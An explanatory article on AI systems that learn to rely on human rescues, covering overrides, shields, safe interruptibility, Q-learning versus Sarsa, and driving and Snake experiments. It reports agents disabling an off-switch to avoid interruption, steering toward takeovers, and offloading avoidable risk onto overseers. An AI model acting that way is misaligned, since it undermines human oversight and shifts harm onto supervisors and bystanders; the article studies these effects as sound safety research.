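# AI systems that learn to rely on people to catch their mistakes

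## What does it mean for an AI system to rely on people to catch its mistakes?

People routinely prevent or repair the harm from AI systems' mistakes. Some are employed to supervise the system, and others just happen to be nearby. When engineers then train the system on records of that work, the records may include the good outcome but omit who was responsible for it. Training can then favour careless behaviour that works only as long as people fix the resulting mistakes.

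A programmer asks a code assistant to change a payment system, but the assistant's version mishandles refunds. A reviewer spots the fault, rewrites four lines and approves the change. The project's history now contains a working change that passed review.

A car with automated steering drifts toward the edge of its lane on a long bend. The driver turns the wheel a few degrees and lets go. The trip ends on time and without damage.

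A driverless car cuts into a gap that is too small for it, and the motorist behind brakes. That motorist never agreed to supervise the car. The car's record shows a completed merge.

In each case a person performed a *rescue*, which is any human action that prevents or repairs the harm from a system's mistake. The *catch rate* is the share of a system's mistakes that people catch before they do harm. If reviewers find nine in ten faults in generated code before release, the catch rate is 90%.

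### Policies, rewards and overrides

A *policy* is the rule a system learns in training for choosing what to do in each situation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm, whose policy turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into the next motor command. A code assistant's policy turns a request and the surrounding files into code.

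Engineers produce a policy in two main ways, which they often combine. In imitation learning, they record people doing the task and train the policy to reproduce what the person did in each recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and is trained to increase its *reward*, a score for the result. For the robot arm, the reward might be 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. A person, a hand-written check or a trained detector has to assign that score, so the reward won't reflect anything the scorer misses.

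Human corrections affect training through both imitation and reward. When a person takes over, they show the system the right action to imitate, but they also change the outcome on which the reward is based. If a grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, training that credits the success to the whole episode can strengthen the action that needed correcting, as Luo and colleagues point out.

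An *override* is a rescue in which a supervisor replaces the system's action with another before or while it takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example from Atari video games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learning program chose an action that the person judged catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead. Each step had a *proposed action*, which the policy chose, and an *executed action*, which the game received after any override. The program also lost reward each time the person blocked its choice. A penalty for actions that make a person step in is called an *intervention cost*.

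No one can watch a program for a hundred million steps, so the researchers trained a classifier on the person's decisions and let it take over the blocking. Software that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while a system runs is called a *shield*, a term *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. Experimenters often use a shield in place of a human supervisor.

A system can look very different depending on whether it is judged by the actions it proposes or the actions that are executed. In the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle entered a zone near the bottom of the screen. None of the executed actions was catastrophic, but the policy kept proposing a catastrophic action about once every hundred episodes.

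### Four situations behind one log

Suppose a company's log lists 100 changes from a code assistant, all merged and none followed by an outage. Quite different events could have produced the same log.

Perhaps the assistant made twelve mistakes because the tasks were hard, and the reviewers fixed them all. It would have made the same mistakes whatever its training had included about reviewers, so it is a fallible tool under good supervision.

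Suppose an assistant made twelve mistakes and reviewers fixed them all, but five came from skipping a test that the assistant could have run in seconds. Training had scored repaired changes as successes, so skipping the test had never lowered the reward. A system is *offloading* when it leaves people with risk or correction work that it could have avoided with less effort overall. Offloading is *learned reliance* when it arises because people rescued the system during training, and the system would be more careful if they hadn't.

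The reviewers may also have stopped reading closely after months of good code. They catch three mistakes and approve the other nine, which are in parts of the program that no customer has used yet. When people check a system less because they trust it too much, this is called *automation complacency*. It can happen even if the assistant's policy is as careful as it should be.

Finally, the team may have agreed in advance that the assistant would draft quickly and the reviewers would handle refunds and tax, where they know the rules better, in which case the twelve repairs were planned. Engineers can train a similar division of work. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent and an overseer learned together until the agent asked for help in at least 97.9% of risky states in each of the ten successful runs.

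The log entry is "100 merged, no outages" every time. Marking the interventions in the log would help, but the cause of a success could still be unclear. When a policy and a person both act in one episode, a success may be due to the policy, the correction, or both. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) describes this ambiguity for robots. The situations can also overlap. Reviewers may grow complacent about an assistant that has learned to depend on them, and then they correct its carelessness less and less.

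In the Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues concluded that the program kept proposing catastrophic actions because it kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was. When they froze the policy so that it stopped learning, the rate of attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 per episode to 0.003, and when they also removed the randomness from its choices, the rate fell to zero. The shield was therefore catching errors. A policy that had learned to leave danger to its overseer would produce the same steady trickle of blocked proposals, so the cause shouldn't be guessed from that pattern alone.

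### A test for learned reliance

A system's mistakes reflect learned reliance, rather than ordinary error, if the system would have been more careful had people not rescued it during training. Being careful here means taking extra time or effort to make a mistake less likely or less harmful, such as by running the tests, slowing before a bend or waiting for a larger gap in traffic.

The full test trains two copies of a system from the same starting point on the same tasks. For one copy, π<sub>R</sub>, people or a shield catch the mistakes, and training scores the outcome after the rescue. For the other, π<sub>0</sub>, mistakes run their course and the damage counts against the reward. The experimenter then puts both trained policies in identical situations and measures C, the rate at which each takes the careful action. If π<sub>R</sub> has learned to rely on rescues, we should find C(π<sub>0</sub>)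 > C(π<sub>R</sub>). Training π<sub>0</sub> with real cars would mean letting them crash, so in practice the test has to be run in simulators.

To find out whether a system makes mistakes because people catch them, we have to train it without rescues, not just withdraw them afterwards. Removing the reviewers after training shows how much damage they had been preventing. Saunders and colleagues' count of blocked attempts estimates the same quantity without letting the damage happen. Neither figure explains why the policy makes the mistakes, because a system that is merely fallible will also do harm without reviewers.

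Deleting the rescued episodes from the data doesn't work either. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a short example in which an agent chooses between action *a*, worth 1/3 on average, and action *b*, worth 1/2 (leaving aside a discount for delay that applies equally to both). The agent should choose *b*. But suppose some episodes beginning with *a* reach a state where an overseer always interrupts, and the engineers drop those episodes from the record. Only the good endings of *a* remain, so its estimated value rises to 2/3 and the agent switches to *a*, the action that leads to more interruptions. To remove the effect of rescues, the training data has to include the consequences of the mistake.

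A deliberate division of work can give the same result on this test, since an agent that trained beside a capable overseer might well act more cautiously if it had trained alone. The definition of offloading separates the two cases by comparing the effort required of the assistant and the reviewer. If the assistant skips a test that would take it ten seconds, and a reviewer has to spend ten minutes as a result, the assistant is offloading. If a reviewer can settle in one minute a tax question that the assistant would still get wrong after an hour, it makes sense to leave the question to the reviewer.

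Learned reliance also differs from a response to the prompt, the text that a language model receives with a task. A model may take less care because its prompt mentions that an engineer will check the result, and changing the prompt may bring the care back. Learned reliance is part of the policy and can persist when the prompt doesn't mention checking, or when nobody checks. An experimenter can separate the two by testing the same trained system with and without the sentence about the engineer, or by giving the same prompt to systems trained with and without rescues. The two may still be connected, since training with prompts that announced the rescues could teach a system to take less care specifically when it reads such an announcement.

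Neither of them requires intent. The agent that switched to action *a* compared two averages and took the larger, and nothing in that calculation represented an overseer. Calling such a system reliant describes who bears the consequences of its mistakes and how its behaviour came about. Some systems may also represent the fact that a person will step in, which would be worth knowing, but this doesn't change the result of the test.

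### Moral hazard and hidden effort

Economists call a human version of this *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss from a failure. For example, a driver might have a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs 10,000. Careful driving would halve that chance but take time and trouble worth 50 a year to the driver. It would save an uninsured driver 100 a year on average, which makes it worth the effort, but would save a fully insured driver nothing.

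The insurer would like to cover only careful drivers, but it can't see how people drive, only whether they have accidents. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) derived the best contract for cases like this, where effort is hidden. If care makes accidents less likely, the best policy must include a deductible, a part of each loss that the driver pays. In the example above, the deductible has to exceed 5,000 before careful driving is worth its cost to the driver, because care prevents an accident in only one year out of a hundred. Holmstrom also proved, within the model, that any additional information about the hidden action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off.

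The parallel with training is fairly close. A reward that grades only the final, repaired outcome works like full insurance, and a penalty for intervention works like a deductible. A record of who did what, and when, serves as the extra information. But Holmstrom's driver understands the contract and dislikes effort, while a policy may do neither. Training moves a policy toward whatever scored well. If being careful has no downside for the system, full rescue removes the reward for care but doesn't reward carelessness, so some other pressure, such as a bonus for speed, would have to make the system careless.

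### Where the idea came from

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how human interventions during training could distort what a reinforcement-learning agent learns, even when its designers have chosen the reward correctly. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its designers cared more about bringing in the boxes from outside.

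This robot learns to avoid interventions. Avoidance was the main worry in 2016, especially the possibility that an agent would disable its own off switch. But Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to induce them, and to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, describes the aim of not inducing interruptions as making sure agents don't try to force their programmers to intervene.

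The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Armstrong's research centre at Oxford, came closer to the worry about dependence. Its announcement warned against letting an agent learn about control procedures that "will not exist once the agent is on its own". Its example was a Mars rover training on Earth. Whenever the rover goes out of bounds, engineers shut it down, return it to its starting point and restart it. A rover that had learned that crossing the boundary was harmless would be in trouble on Mars, where no engineers could reset it.

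El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarised the 2016 definition as requiring the learned policy to have the same expected value whether or not training allows interruptions. This is the closest published definition to the counterfactual test, but it is broader because it also covers the warehouse robot's avoidance. In the paper's thought experiment, two self-driving cars on a narrow road earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's restraint keeps the cars from colliding, but he is unable to brake when it snows and he needs to.

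Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, consider a car whose supervisor overrides it in training to keep it on the road but will not do so after deployment. They write that the policy "should not learn to rely on the presence of these interventions". They show that whether a policy learns to rely on them depends on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms ignore overrides and others adapt to them.

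## Why would training on rescued mistakes make a system less careful?

A small calculation shows how rescues can make a careless choice score better than a careful one.

A delivery robot can take a careful route or a fast one. The careful route always gives a reward of 8. The fast route gives 10 when the trip goes well, but one fast trip in ten fails and gives −100. With nobody supervising, the fast route's average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot should learn to take the careful route.

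Now add a supervisor who catches a share c of the failures. A rescued trip finishes a little late and pays 9. The average for the fast route becomes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [9c − 100(1 − c)] = −1 + 10.9c

At a catch rate of 95%, the fast route is worth 9.355, and the robot should learn to take it. The two routes are worth the same at a catch rate of c = 9/10.9, or about 82.6%, so a supervisor who catches 80% of failures leaves the robot careful, but a better one who catches 90% makes it careless.

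The fast route is as dangerous as it was before. The robot's own driving contributes −1 to the route's score of 9.355, and the supervisor's rescues contribute the other 10.355. A rescued trip also scores higher than a careful one, 9 against 8, so a training method that compares single trips will count a near-disaster in the fast route's favour.

### Four ways to score a rescue

At a 95% catch rate, 1,000 fast trips produce about 900 successes, 95 rescues and 5 uncaught failures. What the robot learns depends on what its engineers do with the 95 rescues.

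| How engineers score a rescued trip | Average for the fast route | Better-looking route |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the outcome, 9, to the robot's choice | 9.355 | Fast |
| Delete the trip from the data | 8.5/0.905, about 9.39 | Fast |
| Credit 9 but charge 20 for the rescue | 7.455 | Careful |
| Score it −100, as if nobody had helped | −1 | Careful |

Crediting the outcome to the robot's choice rewards the robot for a success that depended on the rescue. *Safety filters*, which correct a controller's unsafe actions, can have the same effect. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a learning algorithm behind a filter works in a safe environment instead of the true, unsafe one, and that the agent may come to depend on the filter.

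This does no harm if the filter catches everything and stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent behind a filter that prevents every violation, and blocks no more than it has to, converges to the best policy within the safety limits. The agent can do so without learning anything about safety. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train and run behind the same filter, and they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because training exposes them to the consequences. Human supervisors are less reliable, since they miss some failures and can start to miss more.

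Deleting the rescued trips causes a different error, because it removes most of the failures from the data. With 900 successes and 5 failures left, the fast route seems to fail about once in 180 trips instead of once in ten. Its average score also rises slightly, because the deleted trips scored 9, below the average of 9.355. Deletion can mislead even if the overseer doesn't interrupt every time. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* notes that the bias persists when the chance of interruption is constant and close to 1.

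Training data can also lack failures when nobody has deleted them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes policies for controlling moving agents, trained with a safety filter in groups of three. When two of these policies were tested with sixteen agents, every episode had collisions. The paper attributes this to training data that contained no crowded near-collisions.

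The remaining cause is that the payoff of 9 accounts for the late arrival but not the supervisor's work. If a rescue takes effort equivalent to 20, the fast route is worth 7.455 to the robot and supervisor together, and the careful route is better. If it takes only 5, the fast route is worth 8.88, and it makes sense to leave the failures to the supervisor. The break-even point is about 14.3. Without some figure for the supervisor's effort, engineers can't distinguish offloading from a sensible division of work.

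The supervisor may spend more of that effort on watching than on rescues, because catching the 95 means watching all 1,000 trips. If careful trips need no watching, counting the effort of watching as 1.4 per trip is enough to cancel the fast route's advantage.

Penalizing each rescue works for a robot that will keep its supervisor, provided the penalty matches the real burden of a rescue. If the robot will later work alone, it is better to score each rescued mistake as the failure it would have been without help. That score is harder to obtain because the supervisor steps in before the harm, so nobody sees what would have happened. Suppose the supervisor also stops 50 fast trips that would have ended well. If engineers score those at −100 too, the fast route's average drops to −6.5, well below its true value of −1.

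### What a policy copies from the logs

Imitation learning can pass on carelessness even without a reward signal. Suppose engineers train a new policy to imitate the logs of the 995 fast trips that ended well. The logs contain 995 examples of choosing the fast route but only 95 of getting out of trouble, and in all 95 the supervisor was in control. If the engineers leave out the steps under human control because the robot didn't take them, the new policy learns to take the risky route but not how to recover.

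Some methods do use the human steps. *MILE* (2025) trains on the person's action wherever a person stepped in and on the robot's own action everywhere else. It also learns to predict when a person will step in, which helps because a new policy should avoid the moments just before a takeover. A simpler method that trained on the same actions without this prediction would copy the robot's approach to the danger, only because the supervisor hadn't reacted yet.

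A policy may also learn to act safely only when it receives a signal that disappears after training. *SafeBranch* (2026) describes an agent that learned physical tasks with a critic's guidance in its input. When it had to clean a fan without that guidance, it proposed wiping the fan with a wet paper towel while the power was still on, an action the critic had rejected during training. An agent trained on the same examples without the guidance switched the fan off first. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

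### A model of overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt used a model of overrides to compare learning algorithms. They started with the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another, a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

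The Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds an action-selection function, P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy itself chooses a, but the two can differ when there is a supervisor. Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a policy before allowing it to act.

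To apply the model to the delivery robot, split the fast trip into two decisions. Nine times in ten the fast route leads straight to the goal and pays 10. One time in ten it leads to a danger point, where the robot can stop, for a payoff of 9, or carry on, for −100. Suppose the robot's current policy is to carry on and the supervisor changes this to a stop 95% of the time. Then P<sub>A</sub>(stop | π, danger) = 0.95, although π(stop | danger) = 0. The algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compare would value the fast route differently at this stage. (The figures below set γ to 1.)

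*Evolution strategies* try many slightly different policies and move toward those with the highest total reward. They use only the policy and its score, and the score includes the effects of whatever the supervisor did, so the fast route scores 9.355. Langlois and Everitt call this objective "reward maximisation", and it leads to the best policy for a world where the overrides continue.

*Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from each action a in each state s. After every step it moves the estimate toward

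reward + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. The formula assumes that the best action in the table will come next. The supervisor's overrides have already shown that stopping pays 9, so the fast route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. P<sub>A</sub> doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores overrides is correspondingly short: its equations are the same as for a task without overrides, so they have the same solution.

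*Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. An override creates two candidates for that action, and Langlois and Everitt define a version of Sarsa for each. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the policy would choose. The robot's policy is at first to carry on, so the fast route is worth −1, just as it would be without a supervisor. Once the policy changes to match the table and stops at the danger point, the value rises to 9.9. Virtual Sarsa therefore reaches the same policy as Q-learning.

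*Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that was actually executed, which is a stop 95% of the time, so the fast route is worth 9.355. But at the danger point itself, the table lists −100 for carrying on and 9 for stopping, as if the robot's choice were sure to be executed. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for overrides in future steps but not in the current one. In some tasks its equations have no solution, because every policy that fits the table changes the overrides, which in turn changes the table.

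In this example, all three table-based algorithms learn to stop at the danger point. When the log records the executed action, an override also serves as a demonstration. A robot that stops on its own earns 9.9 from the fast route without help, so taking that route is no longer careless.

Evolution strategies have much less to gain from learning to stop when a supervisor is present. Without a supervisor, learning to stop would raise the fast route's value from −1 to 9.9, a gain of 10.9. With a supervisor who has a 95% catch rate, the gain is only 0.545. Suppose the robot must keep a lookout to stop in time, and this lowers the value of each trip by 1. Without a supervisor, the robot would do best to take the fast route with a lookout, for a value of 8.9. With one, it would do better to skip the lookout, for a value of 9.355, and so would learn to rely on the supervisor.

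### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Off-Switch, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. Half the time, an interruption stops the agent at a cell on its path and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a detour to press a button. The designers want it to leave the button alone, although pressing it earns more reward on average.

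In Whisky-Gold, an agent heading for gold worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky on the way for 5 more. After drinking, it acts at random most of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, where random moves replaced 90% of the agent's choices after it drank and tended to lead it away from the gold. In Whisky-Gold, the designers want the agent to anticipate the changes to its actions and avoid the whisky.

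Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but pressed the button. Each algorithm got only one task right, and which one depended on whether it took account of changes to its actions. In Off-Switch, though, individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt think was probably due to the fixed learning rate they used there.

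Earlier researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, while an on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy that is acting. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. They also repaired Sarsa with a one-line change, so that it updates with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one executed during an interruption. Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change, is still on-policy but reaches the same result as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt therefore conclude that the difference depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies, not on whether it is on-policy.

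In both grid worlds, changes to the agent's actions reduce its reward, so the experiments show algorithms avoiding overrides rather than depending on them. The theorems also cover helpful overrides, because they hold for any action-selection function, but they describe only behavior in the limit of endless training. Experiments in which people take over from a driving policy test helpful overrides more directly.

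### When Q-learning stops ignoring rescues

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely many times. A perfect supervisor makes that impossible, because every attempt to carry on at the danger point turns into a stop, and the table entry for carrying on never changes from its starting value. If that value is 0, stopping has the higher value, 9, and the robot learns to stop. But engineers sometimes start the table with high values to encourage exploration. If the entry for carrying on starts at 20, the robot will keep proposing it, even though the supervisor blocks it every time.

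Designers usually get an agent to try new actions by making it choose at random some of the time. Langlois and Everitt warn that this may not be enough, because the supervisor can override the random choices too. Orseau and Armstrong instead let a small share of interruptions fail to take effect, and slowly reduce that share during training. In one schedule, it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. Each failed interruption lets a possible mistake go ahead, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

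The log also has to record the action that was executed, even when the agent proposed a different one. Leike and colleagues found this when they tested Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, in Off-Switch. In the interruption cell, Rainbow would propose "left" while the executed action was "up". Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted, only after the researchers changed their code to train on "up".

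If engineers record the proposed action instead, the robot treats the override as part of the environment's response to that proposal. In every hundred visits to the danger point, carrying on then leads to 95 rescues and 5 disasters, so its average value is 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 instead of −100. Stopping is still better, at 9, but by much less. With a perfect supervisor both actions are worth 9, so the robot doesn't learn to prefer stopping. In Whisky-Gold, recording the proposed action improves the result. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, so designers can get both tasks right if they decide for each kind of intervention whether the agent should learn from it.

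For many rescues, designers can't avoid this problem by choosing Q-learning, because it ignores help only when a person replaces the system's action. The driverless car that cut into a gap did complete its merge, and a code reviewer makes repairs after the assistant has submitted its work. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, these rescues are part of the transitions between states, so Q-learning learns from them as it does from everything else in its surroundings.

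Even with overrides, an accurate log can mislead if the supervisor sees more than the system does. In the model, the supervisor's decision depends only on the policy and the state, and the state includes everything that affects the outcome. Suppose instead that the supervisor notices ice that the robot's sensors miss. Before each of 95 trips that would have failed on the fast route, the supervisor switches the robot to the careful route. The log correctly lists these as careful trips. That leaves 900 successes and 5 failures on the fast route, for an average of about 9.39, the same as if the rescued trips had been deleted.

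Recording the executed action is already an option in robotics. *SmoothRL* (2026) calls human intervention before a failure a standard part of reinforcement learning on real robots. Its method stores the commands actually issued, including those from people. *Safety Filtering While Training* suggests storing the filter's safe action when the learning algorithm is off-policy.

The choice is harder for on-policy algorithms. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared four kinds of training record in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022): the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty whenever the shield intervened, the executed action, and the penalised proposal together with the executed action. They tested these on a simulated two-dimensional drone with five algorithms and ten runs of each. The proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

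Recording the executed action helped when the shield moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when the shield substituted a random safe action. The harm was clearest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that developers also use to fine-tune language models. PPO assumes that its training data came from its current policy, but that policy may almost never choose the substituted action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the executed action only with off-policy methods. Their drone task was simple, and they caution that a penalty could fail elsewhere if the agent learns to exploit it.

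### From small tables to large networks

A table has a separate entry for every action in every state, so learning about one doesn't change the others until an update connects them. A large neural network computes all its outputs from the same weights, so an update after one situation changes its behaviour in others, and the convergence proofs for tables no longer apply.

Leike and colleagues' results suggest the main pattern can carry over to small neural networks. Rainbow drank the whisky, as Q-learning does, but learned to avoid it when the researchers gave it a Sarsa update. A2C, an on-policy neural-network method, learned to press the button in Off-Switch. These networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable.

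Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several executed steps before it relies on its own estimate of the rest. In those experiments, Leike and colleagues shortened this to a single step because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The more executed steps go into an update, the more the result depends on what the overrides did. This matters for larger systems because training on whole-episode reward is the extreme case. It uses the final score and no estimate of what the best next action would have been, so every rescue in the episode counts toward the score.

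Training of this kind often uses a *policy gradient*, which makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed. There are fewer theoretical results about policy gradients than about tabular methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy gradients can easily learn to ignore interruptions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic whole-episode version, in one small experiment where the environment tended to execute the actions that the policy favoured least. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms and earned the lowest average reward. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation to future work.

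*Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) derives part of the answer. If I(s) is 1 in states where a fixed backup policy takes over and 0 elsewhere, the update for action a in state s is proportional to

(1 − I(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

The middle factor is the change to the network's weights that makes action a more likely. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after a, including the effect of all later takeovers. In a state where the backup policy takes over, the first factor is zero, so the policy learns nothing directly. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) reaches the same result and describes the intervention as a mask on the policy's updates.

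At the start of the delivery robot's trip, the fast route gets credit for the rescues that follow, so its value is 9.355, against 8 for the careful route, and training makes the robot more likely to choose it. At the danger point, the robot learns nothing from 95 visits in 100, because the supervisor has taken over. Under Empirical Sarsa, the fast route gets the same credit, but the robot learns from the override that stopping yields 9. A common way to restore this lesson is to also train the policy to imitate the intervention.

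The derivation assumes that takeovers depend on the state and not on what the policy has just proposed, but a code reviewer reacts to the proposal. If training then applies the final score to everything the assistant wrote, the faulty lines get the same credit as the sound ones. Whether this makes the assistant careless depends, as with the robot, on how much extra effort care takes and how many mistakes people catch.

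Off-policy learning doesn't make larger networks immune either. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* tests soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. Without the filter, the trained SAC policy collided in 98.3% of episodes. The paper attributes this to *action aliasing*, in which a filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward, just as the robot earns 9 at the danger point whether it stops or carries on. A variant using implicit Q-learning, which stays close to actions already in its data, collided in only 8.0% of episodes, so the choice of algorithm matters for neural networks too. The researchers removed the filter only after training, so the 98.3% doesn't show whether the filter had made the policy less careful.

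## Has learned reliance been shown in controlled experiments?

Some evidence suggests it has, mostly from simulations. In a driving simulator, a car that trained with a human supervisor learned to head for the edge of the road, where the supervisor would take over, but this result comes from a single run. In the game Snake, agents that trained behind a shield won fewer games without it than an agent that had never had one, but they may simply never have learned what the shield was protecting them from.

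### A car that headed for the edge of the road

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person supervised a simulated car as it learned to drive. The person sat at a steering wheel, pressed a paddle to take over when danger was close, and drove until the car was safe. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 8,316 of those steps. The researchers then tested the car on new roads without the person.

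The agent got no reward for driving well. It learned from the takeovers, by maximising the average of

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q<sub>int</sub>(s, a)

Q is a learned estimate of how good an action is. At each takeover, training raises Q for the person's action and lowers it for the action the person rejected. As in Q-learning, training also updates each action's Q using the value of the state it led to. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its choices are more varied, so this term encourages exploration. Q<sub>int</sub> is the expected total intervention cost from that point on.

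For each takeover, the intervention cost is

C = 1 − (a<sub>n</sub> · a<sub>h</sub>) / (‖a<sub>n</sub>‖ ‖a<sub>h</sub>‖)

where a<sub>n</sub> is the agent's proposed action and a<sub>h</sub> is the person's. Each action is a short list of numbers for steering and for acceleration or braking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the cost is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Only the direction matters. If both brake in a straight line, the agent pays nothing, even if the person brakes much harder. The agent pays only at the first step of a takeover.

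With this cost, the agent reached its destination in 83% of test episodes, averaged over three training runs, compared with 98% for the human expert. Li and colleagues also trained a comparison agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with nobody to rescue it and a penalty for every crash. It succeeded in 82% of test episodes and crashed about as often as the supervised agent (0.73 times per episode, against 0.79). The two agents used different algorithms and very different amounts of data, so this is only a rough version of the test for learned reliance, but it gives no sign that the supervised agent had become careless.

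When the researchers removed the intervention cost, success fell to 0%. The agent drove straight toward the road's boundary, which had made the person take over during training. The person's actions had high learned values, and some of that value spread back to the steering that had caused the takeover. In the test nobody took over, and the car left the road.

A flat penalty of 1 for every takeover also led to 0% success, because the car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the person's reaction time. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its own mistake, and a flat penalty then discourages the correction. Under the cosine formula, the penalty is small if the agent's correction resembles what the person does.

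The researchers ran each of these variants only once, with one person supervising. The design also made reliance unusually likely, because takeovers were the agent's only evidence of what good driving was. The delivery robot earns reward from its deliveries, and its supervisor protects that reward, but in this experiment the value came from the takeovers themselves. A car that also earned reward for covering distance might have had less incentive to seek takeovers.

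Leaving out the intervention cost doesn't always have this effect. Li and colleagues also tested intervention weighted regression, which trains a policy to imitate the person and gives extra weight to takeovers. It has no penalty for takeovers, but its agent still succeeded in 64% of tests without the person. The method only imitates, so it has no value estimates that a takeover could inflate. However, this agent also had the advantage of starting with 30,000 recorded steps of human driving.

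*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) tests a later method in the same simulator. Takeovers became rarer over 20,000 training steps, and the agent drove its test routes with no expert present. This supports the finding that a car can learn from takeovers and then drive without them. The 0% result without an intervention cost still needs to be replicated.

### Snake with and without a shield

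*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compares agents trained with and without rescues in a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The rescues come from a shield, which estimates the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps for each available path at a crossing and blocks the paths that are too dangerous.

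The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. Each agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. One agent trained without a shield. Another trained behind a strict shield, which blocked any path with more than a 1% risk. The other two also lost 100 points for each blocked path, one behind the strict shield and the other behind a lenient shield that allowed risks of up to 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

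| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked path | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, −100 per blocked path | 741 | 925 |

The four agents perform similarly with the shield on, and the one that trained alone comes third, but that agent is clearly the best when the shield is off. The shield added 43 wins for the agent that trained alone and 208 for the agent that trained behind the strict shield without penalties.

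The penalty closed less than half of the gap, 78 of 172 wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was harder to learn from than a crash, because the shield penalises paths that could lead to a collision several steps later. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep it.

Some of the gap probably comes from missing experience. Without the penalty, an agent neither gains nor loses anything when the shield blocks a path, so it can't learn that the path is deadly. But all three shielded agents also concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples, a dangerous way to win that the shield made much safer. This looks more like learned reliance, although the researchers had chosen the rewards to encourage recklessness.

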